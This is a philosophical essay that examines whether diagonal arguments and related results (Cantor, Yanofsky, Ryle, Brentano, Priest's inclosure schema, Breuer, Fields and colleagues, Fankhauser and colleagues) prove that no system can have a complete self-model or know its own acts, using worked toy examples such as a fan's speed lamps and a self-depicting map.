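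The theorem is correct, and Nova Spivack has checked it in the proof checker Lean. It is Cantor's argument with f in place of the swap of 0 and 1, and Yanofsky proved it in this form in 2003. Spivack points out that the proof assumes nothing about arithmetic, computation or the size of the system. He also considers the theorem more general than Lawvere's because it does not need a cartesian closed category, but Lawvere's argument does not need one either. He lists six ways of evading the theorem, including using partial models and substituting one model for another, and has proved that they fail. These proofs support the theorem, but the dispute is over its interpretation.

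Nova Spivack's *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* makes the step from the theorem to self-knowledge most clearly. Spivack treats the altered diagonal as what a system's model would need to contain to represent the system completely. Since the altered diagonal is never a row, he infers that there is always some content about the system that it cannot capture. He applies this to minds, organizations and AI systems, however large.

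As a simple test, suppose a company has offices in Leeds, York and Hull, with 4, 7 and 5 staff. Each office keeps a correct list of the staff numbers at all three, so every row in the table of their lists is 4, 7, 5. Let f add 1 to any number. The altered diagonal is 5, 8, 6, and no office has that list, as the theorem requires. The list is missing because it is wrong about all three offices, and they lack no truth about their staff numbers.

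The same happens whenever a self-model is accurate. Since f changes every value, the altered diagonal is wrong wherever s(a)(a) is right. If the system represents each of its states correctly when it is in that state, the altered diagonal is wrong everywhere, so a complete and accurate self-model would not need to include it.

### A device that always reports its own state

The staff lists concern something that changes slowly, and the office that keeps a list is not the same thing as the number on it. A device that reports its own present state is closer to the case of the knower. An example is a fan that always runs at one of three speeds and has a lamp for each speed on its panel. Only the lamp for the current speed is ever lit. In the table, 1 means lit and 0 means dark.

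| | Lamp for slow | Lamp for medium | Lamp for fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan is running slow | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fan is running at medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fan is running fast | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If we count only these three states, the fan has a complete and always accurate model of its present state. The diagonal is 1, 1, 1. With two values, the swap is the only function that changes both, so the altered diagonal is 0, 0, 0. All the lamps would be dark, which would mean that the fan was in none of its three states. This is false whichever state the fan is in, so the theorem holds for the fan without revealing any gap in its self-model.

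The table lacks five patterns: the one with no lamps lit, the three with two lit, and the one with all three lit. If a lit lamp means that the fan is running at that speed, all five are false in every state, because the fan always runs at exactly one speed. The fan therefore has every report that could be true.

Someone might instead take the lit lamps to show the speeds that the fan could be running at. Then lighting the lamps for both slow and medium would be true of a slow fan, but this would follow from lighting the lamp for slow alone, which is more informative. In setting up his own argument, Szangolies makes the general point that a full specification of a system does not have to list every property, provided that the rest follow from the ones it lists.

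The claim that some function is not representable therefore differs from the claim that some truth about the system is missed. The first is about a table, and anyone can verify it without knowing what the table describes. Establishing the second requires comparing the table with the system to show that the missing row is true and that the system cannot arrive at it in some other way. The theorem shows neither, and the missing-fact claim requires both for every knower.

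The fan is hardly a knower, but its lamps satisfy Nova Spivack's definition of a self-model, and he presents the theorem as a result about all self-models. If the theorem alone implied a gap in self-knowledge, the fan would have one.

### Systems that describe their own descriptions

A defender of the argument can reply that the fan is too simple, because its lamps describe only speeds and not what the lamps themselves are doing. A richer system would also state facts about its own descriptions, as people do when they wonder whether something they believe about themselves is true. Such a system may have good reason to express the altered diagonal.

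The reply is right that some systems face a real limit. Suppose a library shelves its catalogues among its books, and a librarian wants to compile a catalogue of exactly those catalogues that do not list themselves. She handles the existing catalogues correctly, then has to decide whether to list the new one. If she lists it, the entry is a mistake, because the catalogue now lists itself. If she leaves it out, the catalogue omits the fact that it does not list itself. Unlike the fan's missing pattern, this is a fact about the library.

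But the librarian knows that fact, because she has just made the decision. She can also record it in a second catalogue, which will list the first and have the same difficulty with itself. Every catalogue of this kind contains a mistake or omits some truth, but there is no truth that every such catalogue must omit. The missing-fact claim requires a truth that the subject cannot reach by any means. Since a subject can have more than one description of itself, the limits of each description do not establish such a truth.

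Tarski's theorem is the exact form of this reply. A consistent theory of arithmetic has no single formula that defines truth for all of its sentences. It can still express the truth of any one sentence without such a formula, since saying that "7 is prime" is true amounts to saying that 7 is prime.

The reply also applies only to systems that can describe their own descriptions, reverse a description, and apply one to itself, all within the same stock of descriptions. Otherwise there is no reason to expect the altered diagonal to be among them. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) makes a similar point about logic, that a common diagonal step needs accompanying conditions to establish that it is realized. Sifnaios observes that schemes like Lawvere's unify statements of impossibility without identifying the domains to which those statements don't apply.

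Some applications do state their conditions. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) argues that a computer with a fixed limit on its running time cannot simulate itself within that limit. The paper presents this as an instance of Lawvere's theorem, but it lists two separate ingredients, a finite limit and the fact that simulating a computation takes more resources than performing it. The second is a fact about computing resources that no table contains. The result is also relative to one machine and its limit, since a second machine with more time could simulate the first.

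The defender could try to remove the second catalogue by treating everything the librarian knows as a single description. No other description would then record what this one left out. But Cantor's argument would show only that her knowledge, treated as a row, differs from an altered diagonal, and such a difference can be harmless, as the staff lists and the fan show. To find a truth that she cannot know, the defender needs a statement about her knowledge as a whole, such as "this statement is not among the things she knows", and principles about knowledge, beginning with the principle that whatever she knows is true.

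## Whether a diagonal argument shows that no act can know itself

The uncaught-act claim is about acts of knowing, not truths. If it is right, no act of knowing is one of its own objects while it is under way. A diagonal argument seems well suited to proving this, because the diagonal of a table of acts shows whether each act has itself as an object.

### A table of acts

Let K(a, b) = 1 when act a is about act b, and K(a, b) = 0 otherwise. If the uncaught-act claim is true, no act is about itself, so every diagonal entry K(a, a) is 0.

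The altered diagonal is g(b) = 1 − K(b, b), which picks out the acts that are not about themselves. Yanofsky's form of the theorem implies that g is not a row of the table, so no act has exactly those acts as its objects.

Suppose a man hears a church bell, notices that he is hearing it, and later remembers the noticing. If no act is about itself, the table is:

| | Hearing | Noticing | Remembering |
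|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the bell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticing the hearing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembering the noticing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The altered diagonal is 1, 1, 1, so the theorem implies only that none of the three acts is about all three. This was already obvious, because an act about all three would be about itself, and none of them is.

Now suppose that every act is also about itself, so that in hearing the bell the man is aware of hearing it. Only the diagonal changes:

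| | Hearing | Noticing | Remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the bell | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticing the hearing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Remembering the noticing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The altered diagonal is 0, 0, 0, so the theorem implies only that each of the acts is about at least one act. That was also obvious, since each is about itself.

A table for three acts has nine entries, so there are 512 possible tables. The diagonal is all 0s in 64 of them, all 1s in another 64, and mixed in the remaining 384. The theorem is true of all 512, so it rules out none of them. Adding more acts doesn't change this, because the proof works for any number. To show that no act knows itself, we need a further premise that excludes the 448 tables with at least one 1 on the diagonal.

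A 1 on the diagonal marks an act that is about itself, and this involves no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-reference gives two sentences that refer to themselves without paradox. "This sentence is true" leads to no contradiction, and "This sentence contains four words" is false, since it contains five. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", is paradoxical because it also denies its own truth. Similarly, self-reference alone does not make an act impossible, but no act can be about exactly the acts that are not about themselves.

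### Ryle's reason for the zeros

Gilbert Ryle gave a reason to think that the diagonal contains only 0s. In *The Concept of Mind* he calls an act "higher order" if it deals with another act, as when one person mocks, reports or corrects what someone else has done. Children first learn to do this with other people's acts and then with their own. When a man comments on something he has just done, the comment is a new act, and Ryle holds that it cannot be the act it comments on. A commentary on one's own performances must therefore "always be silent about one performance, namely itself".

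Ryle's example is a singing-master who criticises a pupil by parodying each word before the pupil reaches the next. The master then decides to parody his own singing too, including the parodies. He can never catch up, however fast he sings, because a word cannot be a parody of itself. But he can parody each word with the next, so no particular word has to go unparodied.

Ryle thinks this explains why "I" seems elusive and "you" does not. If I describe your day, my description is not one of your acts, so it could in principle cover all of them. If I describe my own day, I add an act to it. He compares this to book reviewing. A review of other reviews does not review itself. A later article can review it, but there would never be a stage at which all reviews had been reviewed.

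His reason gives a short proof that does not use the theorem. Suppose each act has a number, its order, and can be about only acts of lower order. An act about itself would need an order lower than its own, and no number is lower than itself. The proof is valid, but someone who thinks an act can be about itself will reject the assumption.

The assumption is plausible for parody, since an imitation needs an original, but less plausible for statements. Ryle argues that a diarist can never record all his acts, because he always has yet to record writing the last entry. But the last entry might read, "I am writing this in bed with a blunt pencil", which records its own writing.

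A defender of Ryle could reply that the words describe the movement of a hand and leave out the thought that guided it. But a woman might think, "I am thinking in English now", and that very thinking makes her thought true. Ryle's defender might say that she is thinking about her thoughts in general, and that this one merely fits the description. An opponent might say that fitting the description is enough to make the thought about itself. We cannot use the table to settle this dispute, because we have to settle it before we can fill in the diagonal.

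The answer may also depend on how we count acts. Suppose a father reading to his daughter hears himself going too fast and slows down mid-sentence. If the reading and the listening are two acts, the listening is about the reading and neither is about itself. If they are one act of careful reading, then part of that act is about another part while both are under way.

### Awareness that includes itself

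The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano took the opposite view. He held that a person who hears a note is aware of the note and, in the same act, of hearing it. The note is the main object of the act, and the hearing is its secondary object. On his view, every diagonal entry in the table of acts would be 1.

Brentano argued that if awareness of hearing required a second act, awareness of that act would require a third, and so on. Either the series would never end, or it would end in an act the person was not aware of. He rejected both possibilities and concluded that the regress never starts, because being aware of hearing is part of hearing and adds no further act. Brcic and Yampolskiy drew the opposite conclusion from a similar regress.

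Brentano's argument assumes that every mental act is conscious. Ryle attacked this premise in *The Concept of Mind* as part of what he considered the official theory of the mind, on which a person's present thoughts are "phosphorescent", lighting themselves up so that their owner cannot fail to notice them. He thought people find out about themselves much as they find out about others, and make mistakes about both. If he is right, the series can end, because the man can hear the bell and notice that he is hearing it without ever noticing the noticing.

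Evidence from ordinary life does not clearly favour either side. The phenomenologist Jean-Paul Sartre described a man counting cigarettes who, when a friend asks what he is doing, can answer at once that he is counting. Sartre took this to show that the man had been aware of counting all along. But the question may have prompted a new mental act, and the man may answer quickly because he is good at describing what he is doing.

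Sartre, unlike Brentano, thought that awareness is not one of its own objects, even though it includes awareness of itself. Since K records only objects, on his view the diagonal would be all 0s even though people are aware of all their conscious acts. So even a sound proof that K(a, a) is always 0 would not show that an act of knowing is hidden from the knower.

### Does knowing require two things?

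A recent argument for the uncaught-act claim treats knowledge as a relation. In *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, Rickles borrows Douglas Hofstadter's word "jootsing", from "jumping out of the system", for the human habit of stepping outside a set of rules to consider it as a whole. Rickles argues that this habit has a limit because knowing requires a separation between the knower and the known. If a self's knowledge became its own object, a new subject would have to split off to know it, and that subject would remain unknown, as an eye never sees itself directly.

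Rickles thinks the limit would hold even for God. He also uses it against the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued in 1961 that a conscious being can consider itself and its performance without being "other than that which did the performance". Rickles replies that the version of the self that someone considers is always less than the whole.

However, a relation can hold between a thing and itself. A woman can be her own employer, and every number is divisible by itself. Rickles anticipates this objection. He accepts that a relation can point back to the thing it starts from, but replies that either a split then occurs or the relation is not one of knowing. The second half of this reply restates the uncaught-act claim, so he has assumed what he set out to prove.

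He also considers mystical states in which the difference between subject and object seems to vanish. He replies that there is no experience without an experiencer, which he calls a tautology. But this does not imply that the experiencer is missing from what they experience.

### Priest's inclosure schema

Graham Priest, a logician who thinks that some contradictions are true, gives the strongest formal version of the argument. In *Beyond the Limits of Thought* (1995), he argues that attempts to describe the limits of thought lead to contradictions of this kind. In the version about thinking, for any totality of thoughts there is a further thought, the thought of that totality.

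Priest puts such arguments into a common form, the inclosure schema. As Janzen (2017), in *The Paradoxes of Self-Negation*, sets it out, the schema starts with a totality Ω of everything of some kind. It also has a function δ, the diagonaliser, which takes any collection x of things from Ω and gives a single thing, δ(x). The schema has two conditions:

- **Transcendence:** δ(x) is not in x.
- **Closure:** δ(x) is in Ω.

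The two conditions conflict when x is Ω itself. By Transcendence, δ(Ω) is not in Ω, and by Closure it is. For some paradoxes, Priest applies the conditions only to collections with a particular property, such as being definable, and Ω must then have that property too.

For Russell's set, Ω is the totality of all sets, and δ(x) is the set of members of x that are not members of themselves. For example, suppose x has two members, the set of all planets and the set of all oceans. Neither is a member of itself, so δ(x) contains both. But δ(x) is neither of them, so it is not a member of x.

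To prove Transcendence in general, suppose that δ(x) were in x. If δ(x) belonged to itself, it would not belong to itself, since δ(x) contains only things that do not belong to themselves. If δ(x) did not belong to itself, it would be a member of x that does not belong to itself, so it would belong to δ(x). Both cases are contradictory, so δ(x) is not in x. Closure holds because δ(x) is a set. When x is Ω, δ(x) is Russell's set, which contains exactly the sets that do not belong to themselves. This set both is and is not in the totality of sets.

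Most logicians conclude that there is no set of all sets. Yanofsky compares this to a village whose barber shaves exactly the villagers who do not shave themselves. No such village exists, and he remarks that people find this easier to accept than the idea that some collections do not form sets. Karimi and Salehi fit the schema into Yanofsky's framework and prove that if an inclosure exists, negation has a fixed point. In ordinary logic no statement has the same truth value as its negation, so there are no inclosures.

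### The further act of knowing

To apply the schema to the uncaught-act claim, let Ω be the set of all a person's acts of knowing, and let δ(x) be an act whose objects include every member of x. If δ(x) were in x, it would be one of its own objects. So Transcendence holds if no act is about itself. But that premise is the uncaught-act claim, so the schema cannot be used to prove it.

Without the premise, Transcendence may fail. Suppose x contains only one act, and that act is about itself. It is about every member of x, so it could serve as δ(x) even though it is in x. We could avoid this by requiring δ(x) to take place later than every act in x. But Transcendence would then hold whether or not any act is about itself, so it would not be evidence on that question.

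If we grant both conditions for any finite collection of acts, there is always one more act. We can model this by numbering a person's acts from 0 and letting each act be about all the earlier ones:

| | Act 0 | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table continues in the same way forever. Each act is about all the acts before it, and leaves out itself and every act after it. Act 2, for example, is an object of act 3 and of every later act. For any finite set of acts, the act after the last one is about them all. So although every act leaves something out, each is an object of some later act.

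Both the uncaught-act claim and the claim that there is always a further act are true in this model, so even together they don't imply that some act is unknowable. No contradiction arises, because no act in the table is about the whole endless series.

Closure is also false of actual people. A person never knows her last act of knowing, but only because she dies or stops thinking first, and someone else may learn about it. Closure might fail even for an immortal person, if her memory were too limited to keep every earlier act in mind.

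Priest's argument avoids the problem of memory because it requires only a thought of a totality, not knowledge of each member. Someone can think about the population of Peru without knowing of any individual Peruvian, and can likewise think about "everything I have thought this year" after forgetting most of it. The further thought is therefore easier to have than the further act of knowing, but the thinker learns less from it.

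### The totality of all thoughts

Priest's argument about thoughts is his Fifth Antinomy. Janzen quotes the construction from the second edition of the book (2002). It starts with any object, such as Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, followed by the thought of the *Critique*, the thought of that thought, and so on. After this endless series comes the thought of the whole series, and the procedure starts again from there. Priest asks us to repeat it as often as possible and to call the totality of the resulting thoughts T.

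Because the procedure has gone as far as it can, nobody can apply it again to T, so there can be no thought of T. But anyone who has followed the instructions has just thought of T. In the schema, the thought of T is not in T, by Transcendence, and is in T, by Closure.

Priest accepts this contradiction as true. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so he uses a logic in which it does not. One of his reasons for accepting the contradiction is that the paradoxes of self-reference share a structure and should therefore have the same solution. His other reason is the Domain Principle, which he takes from the mathematician Georg Cantor and which says that a statement about all things of some kind has a definite meaning only if there is a definite totality of those things. It follows that nobody can coherently avoid the contradiction by denying that there is a totality of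 all thoughts, because the phrase "all thoughts" already presupposes one.

Janzen replies that T does not exist. The procedure can extend any series of thoughts it has produced, and T is by definition a series that it cannot extend. Similarly, nothing fits the description "the largest whole number", because we can always add 1. Janzen notes that the contradiction cannot be stated without mentioning T, so he considers the paradox solved once we reject T. This solution keeps every thought in the series, and each can still be the object of a further thought.

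Slater, in *The Fallacy in Russell's Schema*, criticises the Domain Principle. He argues that if several assumptions lead to a contradiction, at least one of them is false, and that here the false one is that the totality exists. We can suppose that there is a whole number between 2 and 3, and talk about "that number", without there being one, so talking about "the totality of all thoughts" does not commit anyone to its existence. Slater cites Patrick Grim, who denies that there is a totality of all propositions. Grim compared his denial to saying that there is no square circle, which does not require anyone to refer to something both square and circular.

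Janzen reports that Frederick Kroon questioned Priest's priorities, asking why anyone should give up the law that no contradiction is true to keep the Domain Principle, when they could give up the principle and keep the law. Emil Badici pointed out that we speak of tall people although there is no definite totality of them, because "tall" has borderline cases. "Thought" may be vague too, since it is hard to say where one thought ends and the next begins.

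Valor Abad (2008), in *The inclosure scheme and the solution to the paradoxes of self-reference*, argues that Priest's inclosure schema does not give sufficient conditions for a paradox, so fitting the schema cannot by itself justify one solution over another. *Russell's Schema, Not Priest's Inclosure* (2009) denies that the schema is the theorem Russell used and questions its application to the paradoxes of definability.

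Priest's later work shows that the schema has no special connection with knowers. In *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference* he applies it to vague words, using an example that doesn't depend on anyone knowing or thinking anything. Each man in a row is a millimetre taller than the one before, and the first is clearly short. A millimetre seems too little to matter, so if one man is short, the next must be too. For any collection of short men, let δ pick the first man in the row who is not in the collection. He is either the first man in the row or comes right after a short man, so he is short as well. Applied to all the short men, δ picks the first man who is not short, but by the same reasoning he is short. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) finds Closure and Transcendence in a formal model of AI systems that modify themselves.

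Accepting Priest's contradiction would also fail to establish that no act can know itself. On his view, the thought of T both is and is not in T. If it is in T, it belongs to the totality it is about, and so is in a way among its own objects. Someone who agrees with Priest must therefore accept both that at least one thought includes itself and that it does not.

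## Whether a system can contain a complete model of itself

Priest's paradox depends on a thought that belongs to the totality it is about. A map can also be part of what it represents, without any contradiction. In *The World and the Individual* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on a patch of English ground. Because the map is itself in England, a perfect map must show it. The map therefore contains a smaller map, which contains a smaller one still, and so on without end.

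Royce used the map as a picture of the self rather than concluding that such a map was impossible. He thought the self's endless reflections on itself could follow from a single purpose, just as the endless maps follow from one plan.

### A map that shows itself

The arithmetic is easier for a road than for a country. Suppose a straight road runs 600 km north from the south coast, and a surveyor paints a map of it on the verge at a scale of 1:1000. The point on the map that stands for the coast is at the 100 km mark, so a place x km along the road appears on the map at 100 + x/1000 km. The far end appears at 100.6 km, so the map is 600 m long.

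Exactly one place lies on its own image. For that place x = 100 + x/1000, so x = 100/0.999, or about 100.1 km. That place is a fixed point of the function that takes each place to its image, and a pin stuck there could correctly be labelled "you are here".

The problem is the copies around the fixed point, not the fixed point itself. The map of the map is 60 cm long, and the next one is 0.6 mm. The fifth map would be 0.6 nanometres long, about the width of a few atoms, and the sixth would be much smaller than an atom, too small to paint.

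Finer paint would not solve the problem if the road is finite. Divide the road and its verge into ten cells, each either painted or bare, and let the map occupy three of them. The whole can be in 1,024 states and the map in only 8, so under any mapping rule, many different states share a map. This happens with any finite number of cells if the map takes up only some of them. The argument fails for a road with infinitely many cells, because an infinite collection can be paired one-to-one with a part of itself, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. Royce relied on this fact, which the mathematician Richard Dedekind had used to define infinity.

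A finite map leaves out details, such as a pebble or a crack in the tarmac, but it need not leave out the person who made it. If the surveyor falls asleep on the verge at 250 km, her mark on an up-to-date map is at 100.25 km. A second, larger map in France could show the pebbles too.

Even the endless copies may need little room. A note beside the map could read "repeat the whole map here at a thousandth of its size", which specifies every copy at once. Programs can contain their own text by a related method. But the note specifies only what the surveyor meant to paint. A complete model of the road's present state would also have to show the smudges in the paint, then the smudges in the paint used to show them, and so on.

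### Observers inside the system they observe

Physical observers face the same difficulty with their present state. Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem covers classical and quantum systems, whether their laws are deterministic or probabilistic.

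The central premise is proper inclusion. It states that the system has at least two different states in which the observer's own state is the same. An observer who is only part of a system normally satisfies it, since something else in the system could change while she stayed as she was. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the observer could distinguish every present state of the whole system. Then each state of the whole would give her a different result.
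2. Her result is a feature of her own present state, so different results require different states of the observer.
3. By proper inclusion, two different states of the whole share one state of the observer.
4. She has the same result in both, so she cannot distinguish them.

For example, suppose a system consists of a lamp, which is on or off, and a notebook with a single entry, which reads "on" or "off". The entry reads "on" in two of the system's four states, one with the lamp on and one with it off. The notebook has room to record the lamp's state but not whether that record is correct. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) makes the general point that even if an apparatus has enough capacity to represent the rest of the system, its own state alone cannot show that it is correlated with the rest.

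Adding pages to the notebook doesn't help. A second entry that reads "checked" could be mistaken too, and even a notebook with infinitely many pages could be in the same state whether the lamp is on or off. The proof compares states instead of counting them, so it also applies to infinite systems, which the counting argument about the road doesn't cover.

By definition, the observer is in exactly the same state in the two situations she confuses, so they differ in something outside her, such as the lamp, or in how she is correlated with it. The theorem bears on self-knowledge only if the self includes more than the part that holds the results, as a person includes more than their memory. For example, a woman's memories might be the same whether or not a small clot was forming in her leg. She would be ignorant of something about her body, but a doctor with a scanner could tell her.

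The premise fails for the fan with three speed lamps, because each of its states lights a different lamp. But if bulbs can burn out, the panel is dark both when the fan runs at slow speed with a dead slow lamp and when it runs at medium speed with a dead medium lamp, so the panel cannot distinguish all the fan's states. The theorem therefore applies to the fan only if its bulbs can fail, and logic alone does not settle whether they can.

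Breuer's theorem implies that an observer cannot measure the entanglement between himself and an outside system. When two systems are entangled, their joint state contains more than their separate states reveal. Defenders of relational quantum mechanics, which holds that a system has properties only relative to other systems, cite the theorem to support their claim that a system's correlations with itself have no meaning. *Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* calls the link between the theorem and this claim obscure, because a limit on what an observer can describe does not imply any change in how the system physically evolves. The same objection applies to anyone who infers from a subject's inability to describe itself fully that the subject is a special kind of thing.

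*Undecidable classical properties of observers* reaches a similar conclusion by a diagonal argument. It concerns definite properties, which a system either has or lacks. An observer who wants to know whether he observes such a property perfectly can't settle the question by asking a superior observer, because he might misobserve the answer. The paper proves that an observer who perfectly observes one definite property cannot perfectly observe a certain other property that concerns himself. It follows that no observer can perfectly observe his own state. However, knowledge doesn't usually require perfection, since a man who sometimes misjudges his eyesight can still know that he needs glasses.

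### Instruments that measure themselves

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) defend the stronger conclusion that no physical system can determine its own powers of observation. They model a finite system and its environment as two quantum systems that interact only through a boundary with a fixed number of bits. To give its readings of the boundary a meaning, a system needs a reference frame, a physical standard such as a metre stick. Each reference frame reads some of the boundary's bits and needs some of the system's internal parts to run.

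According to their Theorem 1, a system cannot use a reference frame Q to determine any of the following:

- how many parts Q itself needs, how many bits it reads, or its complete input–output function;
- the same facts about any other reference frame in the same system;
- the input–output function or size of a reference frame in any other system.

A final clause applies this last restriction to two components of one system, so that neither can determine the other's reference frames.

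The proof compares the number of bits Q reads, m, with the number of two-valued parts needed to run it. The number of parts is greater than m, and in the simplest case it grows as m² log₂ m, which gives 192 parts for eight bits. Fields and colleagues argue that Q cannot count its own parts because it has access to too few bits. Without that count, Q cannot specify its own design. It therefore cannot determine how many bits it reads, which it would need to know to determine its input–output function. They add that Q cannot access all the bits that other reference frames read.

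This count has a gap, because storing the number of parts takes much less room than listing their settings. Eight bits cannot list the settings of 192 parts, but they can hold the number 192, which is 11000000 in binary. Q can also take more than one reading, and 24 readings of eight bits make 192 bits. The point about other reference frames doesn't hold in general either. If another frame reads only three of the eight bits that Q reads, then Q has access to everything that frame reads.

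Fields and colleagues also have a better argument, based on a theorem of the computer scientist Edward Moore. He proved that no finite series of tests on a machine's inputs and outputs can determine which function it computes. For example, a thousand tests cannot rule out that a machine will behave like a light switch for the first thousand presses and then stop working. A system that learns about itself only by feeding itself inputs and watching the outputs has the same limitation. But a finite number of tests is enough if the experimenter can restart the machine and knows that it has at most, say, ten internal states.

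They also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every program, which function it computes. This is less relevant to finite instruments. An instrument that reads eight bits and has no memory has only 256 possible inputs, so running its program on each one would reveal its complete input–output function. For an instrument that reads several hundred bits, a table of every input and output would be too long to write out, but the obstacle would be the table's length rather than Rice's theorem.

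The words "by means of Q" limit what the theorem proves. Bathroom scales cannot weigh themselves, but their owner can weigh them on another pair or read their weight on the box. To show that a system cannot know something about itself by any means, the proof would have to rule out every other way of learning it. Theorem 1 applies to one reference frame at a time, and does not cover a system that combines results from several frames or receives a description of itself from its builder.

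Fields and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that systems can have models of themselves and use them to influence their own components, but claim that no system can construct such a model purely from its observations or test it against them. They conclude that self-models are at best heuristic, meaning useful but not guaranteed, and that a system can learn one only with supervision from its environment.

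This leaves room for a complete and accurate self-model. Suppose a manufacturer installs a correct wiring diagram in a robot. The robot then has a complete model of its own wiring, even if it could never have discovered or checked the diagram by itself. Similarly, people often know their blood group because a laboratory has told them.

They apply their conclusion to many systems, including neural networks and the human self. As evidence about people, they cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that subjects explained their own behaviour using shared theories of why people act, not its actual causes. This finding suggests that human self-models are heuristic, but it would suggest this equally well if Theorem 1 were false, and it doesn't show that every physical system must resemble people in this respect.

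They conclude in Corollary 3 that every system receives some inputs it cannot predict, and that adding reference frames or higher layers of processing will not change this. They argue that perfect prediction would require a system and its environment to share the same reference frames. The two would then be entangled and would no longer be distinct systems.

They compare this corollary to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with "received" in place of "true" and "predicted" in place of "provable". The comparison is loose, because Gödel's proof constructs a particular sentence that the theory cannot decide, while theirs does not construct an unpredictable input. The corollary also concerns the system's environment. A lighthouse keeper who cannot predict which ship will signal next may still know everything about himself.

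Theorem 1 restricts other observers too. Fields and colleagues note that models of oneself face the same restrictions as models of anything else. So even if the proof were sound, it would not show that a subject is harder to know from the inside than from the outside. Fields and colleagues also infer from the theorem that the environment can judge how far a system's goals extend better than the system itself can. This does not follow, because the theorem places similar limits on the environment.

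### Limits that come from the laws of motion

Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, take a more specific approach. They describe a toy world of classical particles, each with a position and a momentum, in which the laws are deterministic. The subject consists of particles too, and its record, which holds whatever it has learned, consists of their positions. A simple example is a needle on a dial. When the needle measures an object's position, the numbers change as follows:

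| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | 5 | 5 |
| Object's momentum | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Needle's position | 0 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Needle's momentum | 3 | 3 |

The needle now shows the object's position, but the object's momentum has changed by an amount equal to the needle's momentum. The subject could correct for this disturbance if it knew that the amount was 3, but its record contains only positions.

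Fankhauser and colleagues prove that such a subject can learn an object's position or its momentum but not both. In general, it can learn several quantities together only if they are compatible. In this toy world, that means the Poisson bracket, a standard expression in mechanics, is zero for every pair of them.

The subject might try to measure its own momentum first with a second needle. But this would shift the first needle's position by an amount that depends on the second needle's unknown momentum. A third needle would have the same effect on the second, and so on without end. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that lacking direct access to part of one's state does not by itself limit self-knowledge, because one might learn about that part indirectly. In this world, the laws of motion prevent the subject from doing so.

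Even so, the subject can have complete knowledge of a past moment. It can measure the object's momentum with one needle and then its position with another. Afterwards, it knows the object's exact state between the two measurements, but not its state before the first or after the second.

Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026), in *The View from Within*, ask whether the limit disappears if the subject's record is its whole state. They vary three conditions:

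- **The record** can contain nothing, half of the subject's state (such as the positions), or all of it.
- **The initial information** about the systems that the subject uses for measuring can be nothing, half or complete.
- **The kind of learning** can concern the object's state before the interaction, its state afterwards, or both at once. The last kind requires a repeatable measurement, which gives the same answer if someone performs it again straight away.

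These conditions produce 27 cases. In nine of them the record contains nothing, so the subject learns nothing. The following table shows how much the subject can learn about the object in the other 18:

| Initial information | Record | State before | State after | Repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nothing | Whole | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |
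| Half | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Half | Whole | Everything | Everything | Half |
| Complete | Half | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Complete | Whole | Everything | Everything | Everything |

"Half" in the last three columns means that the subject can learn any compatible set of quantities, such as all the object's positions, but nothing more.

A subject that has no initial information and whose record is its whole state can learn everything about an object's past state by swapping states with it. The subject's state is then what the object's was. But the object now has the subject's earlier state, which nobody knew, so a second measurement would give an unrelated answer.

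A subject with half the initial information can learn the object's exact state after the interaction by disturbing the object and its own record in a coordinated way. Similarly, a man who sets a kitchen clock by his watch knows what the clock shows, even if he never saw what it showed before. But the subject cannot choose the object's final state in advance.

Theorem 3.8 covers the repeatable measurements of this same subject, whose record is its whole state and whose initial information is half complete. The subject could learn everything about the object's past through one interaction, or everything about the object's state afterwards through a different one. Through a repeatable measurement it can learn only a compatible half. The subject's record of itself has no gap, so this limit must have another source.

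Complete initial information removes all the limits in the table, even if the subject records only half of its own state. For example, a subject with twice as many particles as the object can use half of its positions to record the object's positions and the other half to record the object's momenta. Its record then determines the object's exact state but not the subject's, because the object is smaller.

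The subject cannot acquire complete initial information within this world, because no process the laws allow makes the initial information about a system more precise, so it must have that information from the start. Gonda and colleagues leave open what might justify assuming the subject has it, but suggest a thermodynamic explanation may be possible.

They attribute the limits to the permitted interactions and the available information, and contrast this with Szangolies's appeal to self-reference. Their subject tries and fails to know a separate object, and does not describe itself. If its initial information changes, the limits change. The limits are therefore physical results about one kind of world and do not hold for every possible knower.

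Gonda and colleagues suggest that we may interpret a whole-state record as complete self-knowledge. This definition is very generous, since even a stone could have a complete record of itself just by being in the state it is in. The model assumes that the subject knows which interaction took place and which initial states were possible, although its record need not contain this information. If the record had to contain everything the subject knows, the subject would also need room to describe how the record came about.

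### Whether an outside observer escapes

None of these arguments excludes a complete model of a system's program. A program can stay the same while the system's state changes, so an observer who confuses two states of a system could still know its whole program. The arguments exclude other kinds of completeness, and they treat outside observers differently:

| Argument | What it excludes | Does an outside observer escape? |
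|---|---|---|
| Royce's map | Showing every detail of a finite whole on only part of it | Yes, with enough space elsewhere |
| Breuer | Distinguishing every present state of a system from inside it | Yes, for that system, but not for a larger one that includes the observer |
| Fields and colleagues | Establishing the design and behaviour of an instrument purely by one's own measurements | No, since the theorem restricts outside observers too |
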